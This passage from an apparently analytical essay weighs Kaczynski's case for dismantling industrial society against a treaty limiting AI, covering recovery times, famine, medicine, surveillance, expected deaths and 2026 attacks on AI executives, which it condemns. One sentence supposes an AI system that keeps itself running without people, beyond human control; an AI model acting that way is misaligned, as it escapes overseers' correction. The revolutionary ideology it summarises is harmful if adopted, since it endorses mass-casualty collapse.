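FC argues that people work harder for a vision than for a restriction. A campaign to restrain genetic engineering, for example, can at best prevent a harm, and few people will devote their lives to keeping the rules in force, whereas revolutionaries can hope for a new world. He also says that reformers hold back because they fear the pain of going too far, while the French and Russian revolutionaries accepted enormous hardship once their revolutions had begun. He thinks a majority never has to join, because a committed minority can lead the rest.

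Kaczynski insists that the revolution's only goal be to destroy the technological system. If the revolutionaries also wanted social justice, he argues, they would have to keep most of that system, because they would need fast transport and communications to enforce justice from the centre, and farm machinery and factories to feed and clothe the poor. He adds that most revolutions try both to destroy an old society and to build a planned new one. In his view, the French and Russian revolutionaries destroyed the old society but failed to build the one they had planned, and he wants only the destruction.

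Kaczynski thought revolutionaries could bring down the industrial system only after its own problems had weakened it. He wanted a small movement to spread an ideology hostile to technology and be ready for that moment. In 1995 he expected those problems to reach a crisis within 40 to 100 years, or between 2035 and 2095.

His examples don't fit his purpose very well. The Bolsheviks promised peace, land and bread, and then built factories as fast as they could. A revolution against industry would ask people to accept less food and medicine permanently. FC concedes that voters would vote out a "green" party that deliberately shrank the economy, because they would blame the party for unemployment and shortages. He therefore wants revolutionaries to avoid taking power until most people blame the system itself. But people who lose electricity in a crisis usually want it back, even if they blame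 the system for the loss.

Restrictions may well inspire little passion, as he says, but the phase-out of CFCs has lasted for decades without much of it, because officials, scientists and firms with substitutes to sell had practical reasons to continue it. A treaty on AI would likewise depend mainly on inspectors and governments.

Timing is an even bigger problem for anyone whose main fear is AI. Many advocates of limiting AI expect a catastrophe within years, and a revolution that can't begin until there is a general crisis could easily come too late to prevent it.

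### Roman roads and refrigerators

FC argues that technology can go backwards, contrary to what many people believe. It distinguishes small-scale technology, which a small community can use without outside help, from organisation-dependent technology, which needs a large and well-organised society. When the Roman Empire fell, village craftsmen could still build water wheels and smiths could still make steel. But the aqueducts fell into disrepair, builders forgot how the Romans had made roads, and European cities did not match Roman sanitation again until fairly recent times.

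Most technology since the Industrial Revolution is of the second kind, and his example is the refrigerator. A few local craftsmen could hardly build one without factory-made parts. If they did manage it, they would have to dam a stream and build a generator to get electricity. The generator would need a lot of copper wire, which is very hard to make without modern machinery. They would also have to find a suitable gas. Building an icehouse would be much easier. FC concludes that if people lost such technology for a generation or so, rebuilding it would take centuries, because they would need tools to make the tools to make other tools.

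*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025), a study of how people could feed themselves without farming, supports the point about interdependence. It finds that if society collapsed, small groups would have trouble making industrial food equipment or maintaining the infrastructure it depends on. Even if they took over a working gas-turbine power plant, they would have to replace important parts every few years.

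The refrigerator argument also helps advocates of limits. Few products depend on more specialised suppliers than AI chips do, and Scher and colleagues thought that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the chip supply chain after governments dismantled it. If complex technologies are hard to restore, governments could remove the hardware for frontier AI and keep simpler technologies such as refrigerators.

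### Every country at once

FC accepts that the revolution must be worldwide. He mocks Americans who panic at the thought of Japan selling more cars, but takes seriously the danger that dictatorships would keep their industry and dominate everyone else. He thinks the risk is worth taking because he considers the difference between democratic and dictatorial industrial societies small compared with the difference between having industry and not having it. He even suggests that industrial dictatorships might be preferable, since they tend to be inefficient and so more likely to break down.

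In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen replies that the revolution would have to be part of a coordinated shutdown in every country. Otherwise, as Kaczynski's own account of competition implies, some countries would keep advanced technology and gain an advantage over the rest. Kaczynski's best argument therefore counts against his own proposal, because the competitive pressure that he expects to defeat limits on AI would be even stronger on a country that had given up its industry.

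Kaczynski's answer is that the end of the technological system in the United States would disrupt the whole world economy and give revolutionaries elsewhere their chance. If collapse spread in this way, industry would be more likely to end everywhere. Suppose that 20 industrial countries each had a 90 per cent chance of losing their industry. If these chances were independent, the chance of all 20 losing it would be only about 12 per cent. If one collapse caused the others, the figure could be much closer to 90 per cent.

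But an economic crisis can spread without ending industry everywhere. World trade shrank drastically in the early 1930s while the Soviet Union rapidly built heavy industry. Governments that feared collapse would also have strong reason to protect their own power supply and food production first.

If even one country stayed industrial, others could trade with it and recover in decades, undoing the revolution. FC's estimate that rebuilding would take centuries assumes that nobody gets outside help. Japan had very little modern industry when American warships arrived in 1853, but it bought machines, hired foreign experts and defeated Russia in a modern war in 1905.

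A country that kept its industry while others dismantled theirs might be the one building advanced AI. Its neighbours would have lost the satellites, sanctions and armed forces they could have used to try to stop it. People who supported dismantling because of AI would then have left its development to the least cautious government.

### A planned end to planning

Kaczynski denies that people can steer a society, yet he needs his revolution to end in a particular way. Moen points out that the revolutionaries are supposed to use modern technology to gain the upper hand, then phase it out and give up their power. Moen finds it hard to see how someone so pessimistic about human affairs could expect this to work. He guesses that Kaczynski did not need to expect success, because Kaczynski valued industrial life so little that he thought any attempt to escape it worthwhile.

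Kaczynski has a reasonable defence here, because destroying a society takes much less foresight than steering one. Writing as FC, he says he has no illusions about creating an ideal society and wants only to destroy the existing one.

Dismantling industrial society for good would require preventing people from rebuilding it. FC says the greatest danger after a breakdown is that industrial society will begin to re-form within a few years, since many people will be anxious to restart the factories. Somebody would have to keep stopping them, in every country, long after the original revolutionaries had died. That would require a steady purpose across generations, which Kaczynski says no society can maintain.

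FC also explains well why revolutionaries change once they win. The Bolsheviks opposed censorship and the secret police when they were outsiders, but once in power they imposed stricter censorship than the tsars and created a more ruthless secret police. FC uses this example to warn his followers against working with leftists, who he thinks would embrace technology as soon as they controlled it. He hopes that a movement with a single goal would avoid this temptation. But a faction that kept its radios and lorries would have a large advantage over one that gave them up, so by his own theory of competition it would probably win.

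FC says that humanity with technology is like an alcoholic with a barrel of wine in front of him, who tells himself that one small drink will do no harm. FC still allows the revolutionaries to use modern technology, but only against the system. It is hard to see why they would find it easier to stop than anyone else would.

### How long industry would stay gone

Recoverability means whether, and how fast, a society that lost its industry could rebuild it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the length of a collapse and the possibility of recovery as separate questions. A society could go without industry for centuries and still rebuild it, so anyone who thinks the loss would be permanent has to explain why survivors could never do so.

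*The Knowledge*, by the British scientist Lewis Dartnell, describes how survivors of a global catastrophe could rebuild basic technology. Luisa Rodriguez, who worked under his supervision, drew on the book in a long draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020 about whether a collapsed civilisation would recover. When she published the draft more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong. She also said she had become somewhat more pessimistic, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder for a very long time.

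#### Salvage, books and coal

Survivors would be surrounded by scrap, so unlike Kaczynski's craftsmen, they would not have to make everything themselves. They could take copper wire from old buildings and generators from old cars. Rodriguez mentions that civilians in the Bosnian War built floating generators out of car alternators, and that in the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. Some refrigerators do not need electricity. Engineers originally took 200 to 300 years to learn to make precise metal screw threads, but survivors could use a single salvaged lead screw to make many more.

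FC expects technical books to be few and scattered after a collapse. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries in the world, about 80,000 of them in countries that have extremely dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books in dry places could last for centuries. Moen thinks that to prevent anyone from using this knowledge, the revolutionaries would have to burn every advanced library, destroy every computer that held scientific articles, and imprison, brainwash or execute everyone with an advanced scientific education. Without something like this, industry would very likely return, and no movement could do it in every country.

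Books and surviving examples do not guarantee that people can recover a lost technology. People in the Torres Islands, in the Pacific, forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were stranded for generations. Europeans mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon's concrete dome was still standing in Rome. Rodriguez also describes how small populations can lose skills, because most pupils are worse than their teachers and a small group produces few who are better. Chip-making would be especially vulnerable, since it depends on the experience of many kinds of specialist.

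Energy could be another obstacle, because miners have already taken much of the coal and oil that is easiest to reach. Rodriguez replies that a single American surface mine produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what all of Britain produced in 1850, and that survivors could reach this coal without advanced equipment. They could also make charcoal from wood. In an essay that Gizmodo's *Could Post-Apocalyptic Humans Reboot Civilization Without Fossil Fuels?* recommends, Dartnell thought that a second industrial revolution would be very difficult for a society with no fossil fuels left. That is a harder case than a collapse today, which would leave a lot of coal. Rodriguez accepts that several collapses in a row might use up what later societies would need.

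#### From 100 years to 33,000

Rodriguez imagines survivors who have lost both industry and farming. She expects farming to return quickly if the climate is suitable, because people invented it independently in several places. The return of industry is harder to predict, since it has emerged only once. Her best guess is that a farming society would need 10,000 years to industrialise with no help from the past. She then estimates how much the remains of the old society would change that figure.

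| Factor | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Natural resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Dislike of technology after the collapse | 0.9 to 1 times |

The low figures multiply to about 2.7 and the high ones to 90, so recovery would take between about 110 and 3,700 years. In her pessimistic version, the first industrial revolution was a lucky accident that would normally take 90,000 years. The same factors then give 1,000 to 33,000 years.

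The result depends heavily on institutions and values, the factor she calls very speculative. Without it, her best guess becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years. The 10,000-year starting point is also little more than a guess, because historians disagree about how unusual the conditions in eighteenth-century Britain were. Some think China came close to an industrial revolution under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), when it had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery. FC notes that of four roughly equal civilisations in the late Middle Ages, only Europe's became dynamic, and concludes that industry needs unusual conditions.

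After Kaczynski's revolution, people would still have farms, smithies and water wheels, much like the British in 1700, so they would be much closer to industry than Rodriguez's survivors. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, and it took a little over 300 years to get from there to today's AI, with nobody knowing what the work would lead to. On this evidence, Kaczynski's estimate of "centuries" is reasonable. It could be too long, since people would have salvage and books, or too short, if the first industrialization depended on luck.

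#### Whether anyone would want to rebuild

Kaczynski doubted that people would try to rebuild industrial society. Writing as FC, he said that enthusiasm for progress is peculiar to modern society and hardly existed before the seventeenth century. After a disaster caused by technology, people might have even less of it.

Rodriguez thinks a taboo against technology would slow recovery by 10 per cent at most. Every group of survivors would have to reject technology indefinitely, despite its obvious benefits, and nobody could force them all to comply without advanced weapons and surveillance. Kaczynski's argument about competition again weakens his case, because the first group to rebuild its workshops could dominate its neighbours. Rodriguez's figure may be too low for the first few generations, who would remember the collapse, but it is hard to imagine the taboo holding everywhere for a thousand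 years.

Recovery might also be partial. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years, in which a society collapses if it runs out of resources or suffers a disaster. In one, a society lives close to the land but has scarce resources. With the settings they chose, its resources last 240 years. It then lies dormant for 100 years and restarts with a tenth of the resources it had, which last 24 years before the next collapse. The society is active for about 38 per cent of the 1,000 years.

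Blanco and colleagues assumed these recovery times without basing them on observation. Every society in their model also restarts, so the model cannot show whether a collapse would be permanent. But it illustrates how industry could return several times without lasting long enough to produce anything as complicated as an AI chip.

### If industry can return, so can AI

Kaczynski's case for permanence leads to a dilemma. If people can rebuild industry, their descendants can eventually build AI, and dismantling has only postponed the danger. If they cannot rebuild it, they have permanently lost modern medicine, abundant food and everything else that depends on industry.

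FC accepts that industrial society may eventually return, but he says that nobody can predict or control events 500 or 1,000 years from now, so the people alive then will have to deal with it. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a permanent solution. But it also means that he is proposing a very long pause, so he cannot reject limits on AI merely because they would not last forever. Both proposals gain time, but they differ in how much they gain, what people can do with it and what they give up for it.

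Dismantling industrial society would probably delay AI for longer than a treaty would, since a treaty might last for decades and rebuilding could take centuries. Natural disasters would be unlikely to wipe people out in the meantime. Rodriguez cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues that the yearly chance of natural extinction is probably below one in 870,000, or less than 0.06 per cent over 500 years. They based it on how long humans and their close relatives have existed.

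People could do far less with that time, however. During a treaty, researchers could study existing models and look for ways to make more capable ones safe, which peasants and blacksmiths could not do. When their descendants rebuilt computers, they would face the same problem with little or no additional research, and they might learn from surviving books that advanced AI was possible and roughly how to build it. They might be wiser than we are, or have records of the danger, but they might just as well be divided into hostile states rushing to build it. A delay of 500 years helps to prevent extinction only if the people at the end of it handle AI better, and dismantling industrial society gives no particular reason to expect that they would.

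Kaczynski might welcome the other possibility, that industry never returns, but most people who fear AI would not. They want to protect humanity's long-term prospects, and permanently losing industry would destroy many of those prospects.

A society might also rebuild its factories and never manage to make advanced chips again. This would avoid the dilemma, but it would lead to a world with industry and without advanced AI, which advocates of limits want to reach now, without a collapse first.

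Nor would a collapse stop an AI system that could already keep itself running without people.

### Withdrawal and gradual descent

Some critics of industrial society want to leave it peacefully or reduce it step by step. Kaczynski tried the simplest option, withdrawal, when he moved to Montana, but he later dismissed it as a solution. Moen quotes his argument that people who live in the wild with society's permission are still on its leash.

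Withdrawing from industrial society does very little to stop it, just as refusing to use AI does very little to stop AI. Withdrawal would end industry only if almost everyone left, and the people who stayed would be left with the factories.

The case for a gradual descent owes a lot to the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who studied how complex societies collapse. He argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding specialists, rules and information. This takes energy and labour, and each addition brings less benefit than the one before, so a society may eventually collapse to a simpler level. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) applies the idea to digital technology, which depends heavily on fossil fuels and mining, and presents deliberate simplification as an alternative to collapse.

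FC allows for a gradual revolution that takes a few decades, but he calls it naive to expect a smooth and orderly one. His example of the "green" party suggests why, since he did not expect a policy of shrinking the economy to survive the first election. An economy that shrank by 2 per cent a year would take about 114 years to fall to a tenth of its size, so in a country that votes every four years the policy would have to survive some 28 elections.

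Public support for dismantling industrial society is hard to find. Supporters of degrowth generally want a smaller economy with good public services, including hospitals, so most of them are not asking for an end to industry. Digital simplification could win wider support, since people who dislike data centres or worry about energy use might accept it if they didn't have to give up anything else. In that form, it is closer to limiting AI than to dismantling industrial society.

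A gradual descent would also need a ban on frontier AI from the start, since a much smaller economy could still train it. A ban that lasted the whole century of the descent would itself have prevented the danger from AI for that long, so people would need some other reason to give up industry. If the ban could not last, the descent would be too slow to help.

### Attacks on AI firms since 2025

No movement has come close to ending industry, but a few people have threatened or attacked those who build AI or support its data centres. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a report that someone associated with the protest group Stop AI had threatened the company's employees. Stop AI alerted security staff at the main AI companies, and the campaign group PauseAI US condemned the threat.

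On 10 April 2026 someone threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Guards put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas. The charges include attempted murder, according to Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026). He pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reported that in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing.

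The suspect's writings suggest that he feared extinction more than the loss of freedom that troubled Kaczynski. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) describes an essay in which he warned that AI would wipe out humanity and praised people willing to kill or die for an idea. He reportedly called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" online, a name from the *Dune* novels, in which humans rise up and destroy thinking machines. The name is usually taken as a reference to Samuel Butler.

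Fortune (2026) reported that someone had also fired 13 shots that month at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman and left a note opposing data centres. Police investigated a second incident at Altman's home. In mid-April, Axios saw no clear trend of AI-related violence. By July, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) described a surge of threats against AI companies, but it reported only one serious attempt at harm.

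Campaigners for a pause condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home at once. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Both PauseAI and Stop AI rejected it, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger thezvi wrote that violence would be immoral even if it worked, and that nothing does more damage to the cause.

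PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had joined its public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had held no role in the group and attended none of its events. Moderators had warned him over one ambiguous message. The group banned him after the attack, and stopped deleting his messages when it realised investigators might need them.

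PauseAI also argued that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because frightened people with no lawful way to act may act alone. Some commentators instead blamed the movement's warnings for violence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a more moderate view, that the AI safety community is not to blame but must work against radicalisation, since people can take arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme acts. Both effects are plausible, but too few attacks have occurred so far to measure either.

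Violence is an especially poor way to win limits on AI. A treaty needs officials to trust one another, companies to admit inspectors and researchers to report violations, and people who fear for their families are less likely to do any of these things. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* first says that the attacks were simply wrong, then makes a similar case for peaceful cooperation. There is also no sign that the attacks slowed AI down. When OpenAI and Anthropic explained their pauses later in 2026, they cited incidents involving their own models and unfinished work on security and alignment.

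## What each course would cost

Whether people would accept either course, and whether they should, depends largely on what they would lose. Dismantling industry would first cost them food.

### Food without industry

Nitrogen makes up 78 per cent of the air, but most crops cannot use it in that form. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to turn it into ammonia, and Carl Bosch developed the process for industry. Carnegie Science's *Green fertilizers could revolutionize agriculture and increase food security* explains that ammonia factories need natural gas or coal and a lot of energy. Village workshops could not replace them, so dismantling the technological system would end the production of synthetic fertiliser.

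About half of humanity eats food that depends on synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. Our World in Data's *World population fed by synthetic nitrogen fertilizers* (2026) puts the share at 48 per cent, or about 4 billion of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive in late 2026. Our World in Data takes this share from a 2008 study by Erisman and colleagues and assumes that it has not changed since. Rosa and Gabrielli separately estimated 3.8 billion people for 2019. Most estimates fall between 40 and 50 per cent, according to Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017), which would be 3.3 to 4.2 billion people today. It is hard to be more precise because better seeds, irrigation and machinery also raised harvests as fertiliser use grew.

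These figures show how many people depend on fertiliser, but the number who would die without it could be lower or higher. It could be lower because about a third of the world's crop calories now goes to farm animals, and people could eat much of that themselves. Farmers could also plant more peas and beans, which take nitrogen from the air, though in late nineteenth-century western Europe these crops typically yielded less than half as much as cereals. Manure is limited too, and today's supply is large partly because synthetic fertiliser is used to grow the animals' feed. Deaths could be higher because dismantling would also remove tractors, electric pumps, pesticides and lorries.

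*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates what would happen if farmers lost nearly all of these at once because a disaster, such as an extreme solar storm, shut down power grids worldwide. It uses a statistical model of present harvests to predict yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which together supply 57 per cent of the calories people eat.

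In the first year, electric pumps stop, but farmers still have enough diesel for their machines and about 12 per cent of the usual nitrogen fertiliser. Yields fall by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. After that the stocks run out, draft animals replace tractors, and the only nitrogen farmers can add comes from the animals' manure. Yields are then 35 to 48 per cent lower than today. Parts of central Europe could lose up to 75 per cent. Africa would lose about 26 per cent on average, because many of its farmers already use less fertiliser and machinery.

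Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger. They lacked suitable data on seed supplies and on how many farmers know how to work without machines. Earlier research had suggested a fall of 60 per cent. They also assumed that supplies would still reach farms and food would still reach cities. A revolution that destroyed the transport system would make both much harder, and the world's food reserves last only four to seven months.

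People in countries that kept their industry could starve too. Rural 21, a magazine on rural development, reports that 1.07 billion people eat food that relies on imported fertiliser, and that another 710 million eat food that relies on fertiliser made with imported gas. If revolutionaries shut down a major exporter of either, they would endanger people who had no part in the decision.

### Medicine, water and length of life

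In 1800 no country had a life expectancy above 40 years, and the world average was below 30, according to Our World in Data's *Twice as long*. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* puts the average at 32 in 1900 and 73 in 2023. Fewer children died, and adults lived longer. In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen suggests that the most important causes of the increase were fertilisers, farm machinery, chlorinated water, sewers, antibiotics and vaccines.

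*Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries* estimates that vaccinations given between 2000 and 2030 will prevent 97 million deaths, or about 3 million for each year of vaccination. Most modern vaccines need sterile factories and reliable refrigeration.

Some of the gains would survive the loss of industry. People would still know that germs cause disease, so they could boil water, wash their hands and dig latrines away from wells. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796 without industrial equipment. Life expectancy might therefore settle somewhat above its level in 1800. But people with type 1 diabetes would die without manufactured insulin, infected wounds would again often kill, and large cities could not pump or chlorinate their water.

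### Sudden and gradual loss

FC concedes in *Industrial Society and Its Future* that many people would die in a sudden breakdown, because the world can no longer feed itself without advanced technology. In a slower breakdown, more of the population decline could come from falling birth rates, though FC still expects chaos and much suffering.

The harm from dismantling the technological system would depend heavily on how fast it happened. If the population shrank by 1 per cent a year because people had fewer children, it would take about 73 years to fall from 8.3 billion to 4 billion. Nobody would have to starve, as long as the fertiliser factories kept running until then. People would still lose modern medicine eventually. A revolution during a general crisis could hardly keep to such a timetable.

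Even one year of warning would help. Moersdorf and colleagues suggest that people could use the first year, while fuel lasts, to build wagons and hand tools and learn older farming methods. But one year is short, because in their model farms need one working animal for every five hectares, and farmers have not bred modern cattle for work.

FC argues that the industrial system will break down anyway, and that the breakdown will be worse the larger the system grows, so it is better to act quickly. This argument holds only if a later collapse is very likely. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, roughly a quarter more than today. If a collapse killed the same share of people whenever it happened, causing one now would kill more people on average than waiting, unless the chance of a later collapse was above about 80 per cent. Waiting would also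 give billions of people decades more life.

### What a halt on AI would cost

A halt on AI would leave fertiliser plants and hospitals running, so most of the loss would be benefits that people never received. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty the world would go without useful AI capabilities and the United States would give up its technological lead. They add that inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and governments might abuse their new powers. They think a race to superintelligence would be worse, but they do not quantify any of these drawbacks.

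Economists' estimates of what AI is worth vary widely. Daron Acemoglu of MIT calculated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7 per cent over ten years, while Robin Hanson estimated in 2001 that economic growth could rise to about 40 per cent a year once machines did most jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu, who review this work, calculate that a computer as powerful as a human brain might need only about $15,000 of hardware. They also discuss a reason for doubt from Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who showed that a few essential tasks machines could not do might hold back the whole economy.

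Forecasts of AI's economic impact also affect how dangerous it seems. A halt would cost little if AI adds less than 1 per cent to productivity in a decade, but there would also be less reason to fear that AI could end humanity. An AI that can do most jobs would make a halt very expensive, but it could also design weapons and build its own successors.

The medical benefits may matter more than the money. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. This is only an informed guess, but suppose such AI would prevent one death in ten. About 60 million people die each year, so each year of delay would result in 6 million more deaths, and a 30-year halt would result in 180 million. Extinction would kill 8.3 billion people, so reducing its probability by one percentage point saves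 83 million lives on average. A 30-year halt would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 2.2 percentage points. The draft treaty's exemptions for medical AI should lower that threshold.

The case against a long halt is much stronger if superintelligence could stop ageing. About 2 billion people alive today would die during a 30-year halt and miss the chance of a far longer life. They are about a quarter of everyone alive, so someone who cared only about living people might want the halt to reduce the risk of extinction by about 24 percentage points. If the risk is only 10 per cent, no halt could reduce it that much. For a five-year halt, the required reduction would be less than 4 points. These figures depend on a medical breakthrough that may never come, but people who expect it have a good reason to prefer a short halt.

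Most people who would lose from a halt could not know it. A patient cannot tell that a cure would have arrived ten years earlier without the halt, but an AI company knows which product it cannot sell. Voters may therefore accept a halt fairly easily while companies lobby hard against it. If the technological system were to be dismantled, nearly everyone would see beforehand what they were going to lose.

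### Whether lasting limits need mass surveillance

A limit on AI could also reduce people's privacy. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom sets out the general worry by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been helpful or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He imagines, for example, that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and an electric current. The very few people who would want to destroy a city could then do it.

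Bostrom argues that a society could survive some black balls only if the authorities could stop almost anyone before they acted. He describes a "freedom tag", a device that everyone would wear around the neck, with cameras and microphones that software would monitor constantly. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Bostrom does not recommend building this system, and he warns that a tyrant could use it. But if people could train dangerous AI on a home computer, a government might need something similar to prevent every attempt.

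Advocates of limits can reply that tracking data centres differs from watching people. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict exports of sensitive equipment. The draft treaty covers groups of chips worth more than about $500,000, so inspectors would have no reason to enter ordinary homes or read private messages. The main exception is the thousands of AI researchers whom officials would interview and track, and who would lose significant freedom as a result.

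This reply will be less convincing if better algorithms make small computers dangerous. From the start, a treaty could forbid monitoring home computers. The limit on AI might not last as long, but people would know in advance how much privacy they were giving up.

Scher and colleagues also admit that a government could abuse centralised data centres, monitored training and lists of researchers. They propose to reduce the danger through international control, narrow powers and transparency. But they mainly argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. Barnett and Scher made a weaker claim in an earlier paper. They rated the risk of a lasting bad outcome, such as a global dictatorship, as medium under both a halt and today's light regulation, and as high only if the United States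 government raced to build advanced AI itself. Neither paper measures these risks, so concluding that a halt need not make dictatorship more likely is safer than claiming that it would make it less likely.

More capable AI could also make surveillance easier by interpreting recordings that people would otherwise have to review. A limit on AI might therefore help protect privacy, although existing models can already do some of this work.

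### Freedom against comfort and long life

Kaczynski would have rejected a comparison based mainly on food, medicine and life expectancy. He thought suffering and even death were better than a long but empty life. In his view, people need goals that take real effort, and they need to reach some of them through their own choices. Finding food and defending a family are such goals. Industrial society makes survival easy, so people turn to what he called surrogate activities, such as pursuing wealth or scientific research, which he thought could never fully satisfy them.

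He also thought that modern people were unusually powerless. A hungry hunter can look for food elsewhere, but an office worker can do nothing about a nuclear accident or a decision made in a distant headquarters. FC also values wild nature, meaning the parts of the living world that function without human management, for its own sake.

This is a serious view, and many people share some of it. People have risked death for political freedom, and few would want to be a contented pet. Long life is not the only thing worth having, and lifespan is a poor measure of how good people's lives are.

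In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, Moen objects that Kaczynski counts the harms that technology causes but not the harms that people suffer without it. Kaczynski worries about power stations failing and complains about bureaucracies and dull office work, but not about drought, oppressive tribes or dull farm work. He admits that people in primitive societies were powerless against disease, but says they could accept it stoically. Moen asks why people today couldn't accept their own troubles the same way.

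Kaczynski answers that disease is part of nature and nobody's fault, whereas other people impose the harms of industrial society. Moen replies that this difference matters when we assign blame, but not when we compare how well people live. Kaczynski has a better defence than Moen allows, because many philosophers think that living under someone else's power is bad in itself, even if that person is kind. This could justify giving extra weight to the harms that people impose, but not giving no weight to a child's death from an infection. Many people also lived under the power of others before industry, as slaves or serfs.

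Kaczynski's distinction between natural hardship and hardship imposed by people also counts heavily against dismantling. If a deliberate revolution led to famine, the revolutionaries would have imposed it on billions of people, most of whom had never agreed to it. Someone who prefers a hard life in the wild is free to try living one now, as Kaczynski did, but someone who needed insulin could not choose to keep industrial society after others had ended it. Kaczynski thought that a freedom society grants is worthless, but Moen points out that, by this standard, nothing industrial society did could count in its favour.

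Wild nature might not benefit for a long time either. If yields fell by half, farmers would need twice as much land to grow the same food, and hungry people would clear forests and hunt. Nature would recover later, but mainly because so many people had died or had never been born.

For anyone who does not share Kaczynski's values, the case for dismantling depends on how much worse extinction would be than losing industry.

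### Extinction compared with collapse

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most readers to think the opposite. With today's population, 83 million people would survive the first war. If they died too, everyone who might have descended from them would also be lost, and Parfit noted that the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years.

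Parfit's comparison is the best moral argument for dismantling industry because of AI. If nothing else could prevent extinction, even a collapse that killed billions might be worth it. But the argument is strongest if the survivors eventually recover. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as one that either ends Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically destroys its potential, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) similarly defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions cover a collapse from which people never recover, so a permanent loss of industry might qualify even if nobody starved. Bostrom wrote in 2019 that a complete end to technological development would be an existential catastrophe.

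People who accept these definitions can still think extinction is worse. If 500 million people lived without industry, with a life expectancy of 35, about 14 million would be born each year, or 14 billion every thousand years. Anyone who thinks most of those lives would be worth living should prefer that world to an empty one, even though humanity would have lost nearly everything else it might have achieved.

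A permanent ban on superintelligence could also waste some of humanity's potential, but the draft treaty's ban would not be permanent. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have had years of success solving AI alignment problems, experts agree that the methods work, and an internationally monitored project can proceed carefully.

Some people reject Parfit's conclusion because they think nobody suffers a loss by never being born. For them, a war that kills everyone is only slightly worse than one that kills 99 per cent, and a famine that kills half the world is about half as bad as extinction.

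### How the ranking changes

The better course depends partly on how likely AI is to cause extinction, which nobody knows. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the risk at about 10 per cent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio estimated a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and Amodei has said 10 to 25 per cent.

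The earlier game between two powers gave each outcome an arbitrary score, but we can also count lives. Consider someone who cares only about people alive today. Suppose that a limit on AI costs 2 per cent of their lives through delayed medicine, as in the earlier example, and then either removes the danger or does nothing. Suppose also that dismantling kills half of them and removes the danger for certain. If *r* is the risk of extinction without a limit and *q* is the chance that a limit works, the expected share of people who die is:

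- *r* with no limit
- 0.02 + (1 − *q*) × *r* with a limit
- 0.5 with dismantling

| Risk of extinction from AI | A limit is better than no limit if its chance of working is above | Dismantling is better than a limit if that chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Never |
| 10% | 20% | Never |
| 25% | 8% | Never |
| 70% | 3% | 31% |
| 90% | 2% | 47% |

At a risk of 10 per cent, a limit is worth trying even if it will probably fail. Dismantling can be the best course only if the risk is above 50 per cent, because below that fewer people would die on average if nobody did anything. The table's assumptions also favour dismantling. If dismantling had only a 50 per cent chance of removing the danger, half of the survivors' risk would remain, and the 47 per cent in the last row would fall to about 22 per cent.

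The result depends heavily on how many people would die in the dismantling. If it killed only a tenth of humanity, dismantling would, at a 25 per cent risk, be better than any limit with less than a 68 per cent chance of working. But only a gradual descent could keep deaths that low, and a ban on AI would have to last throughout the descent.

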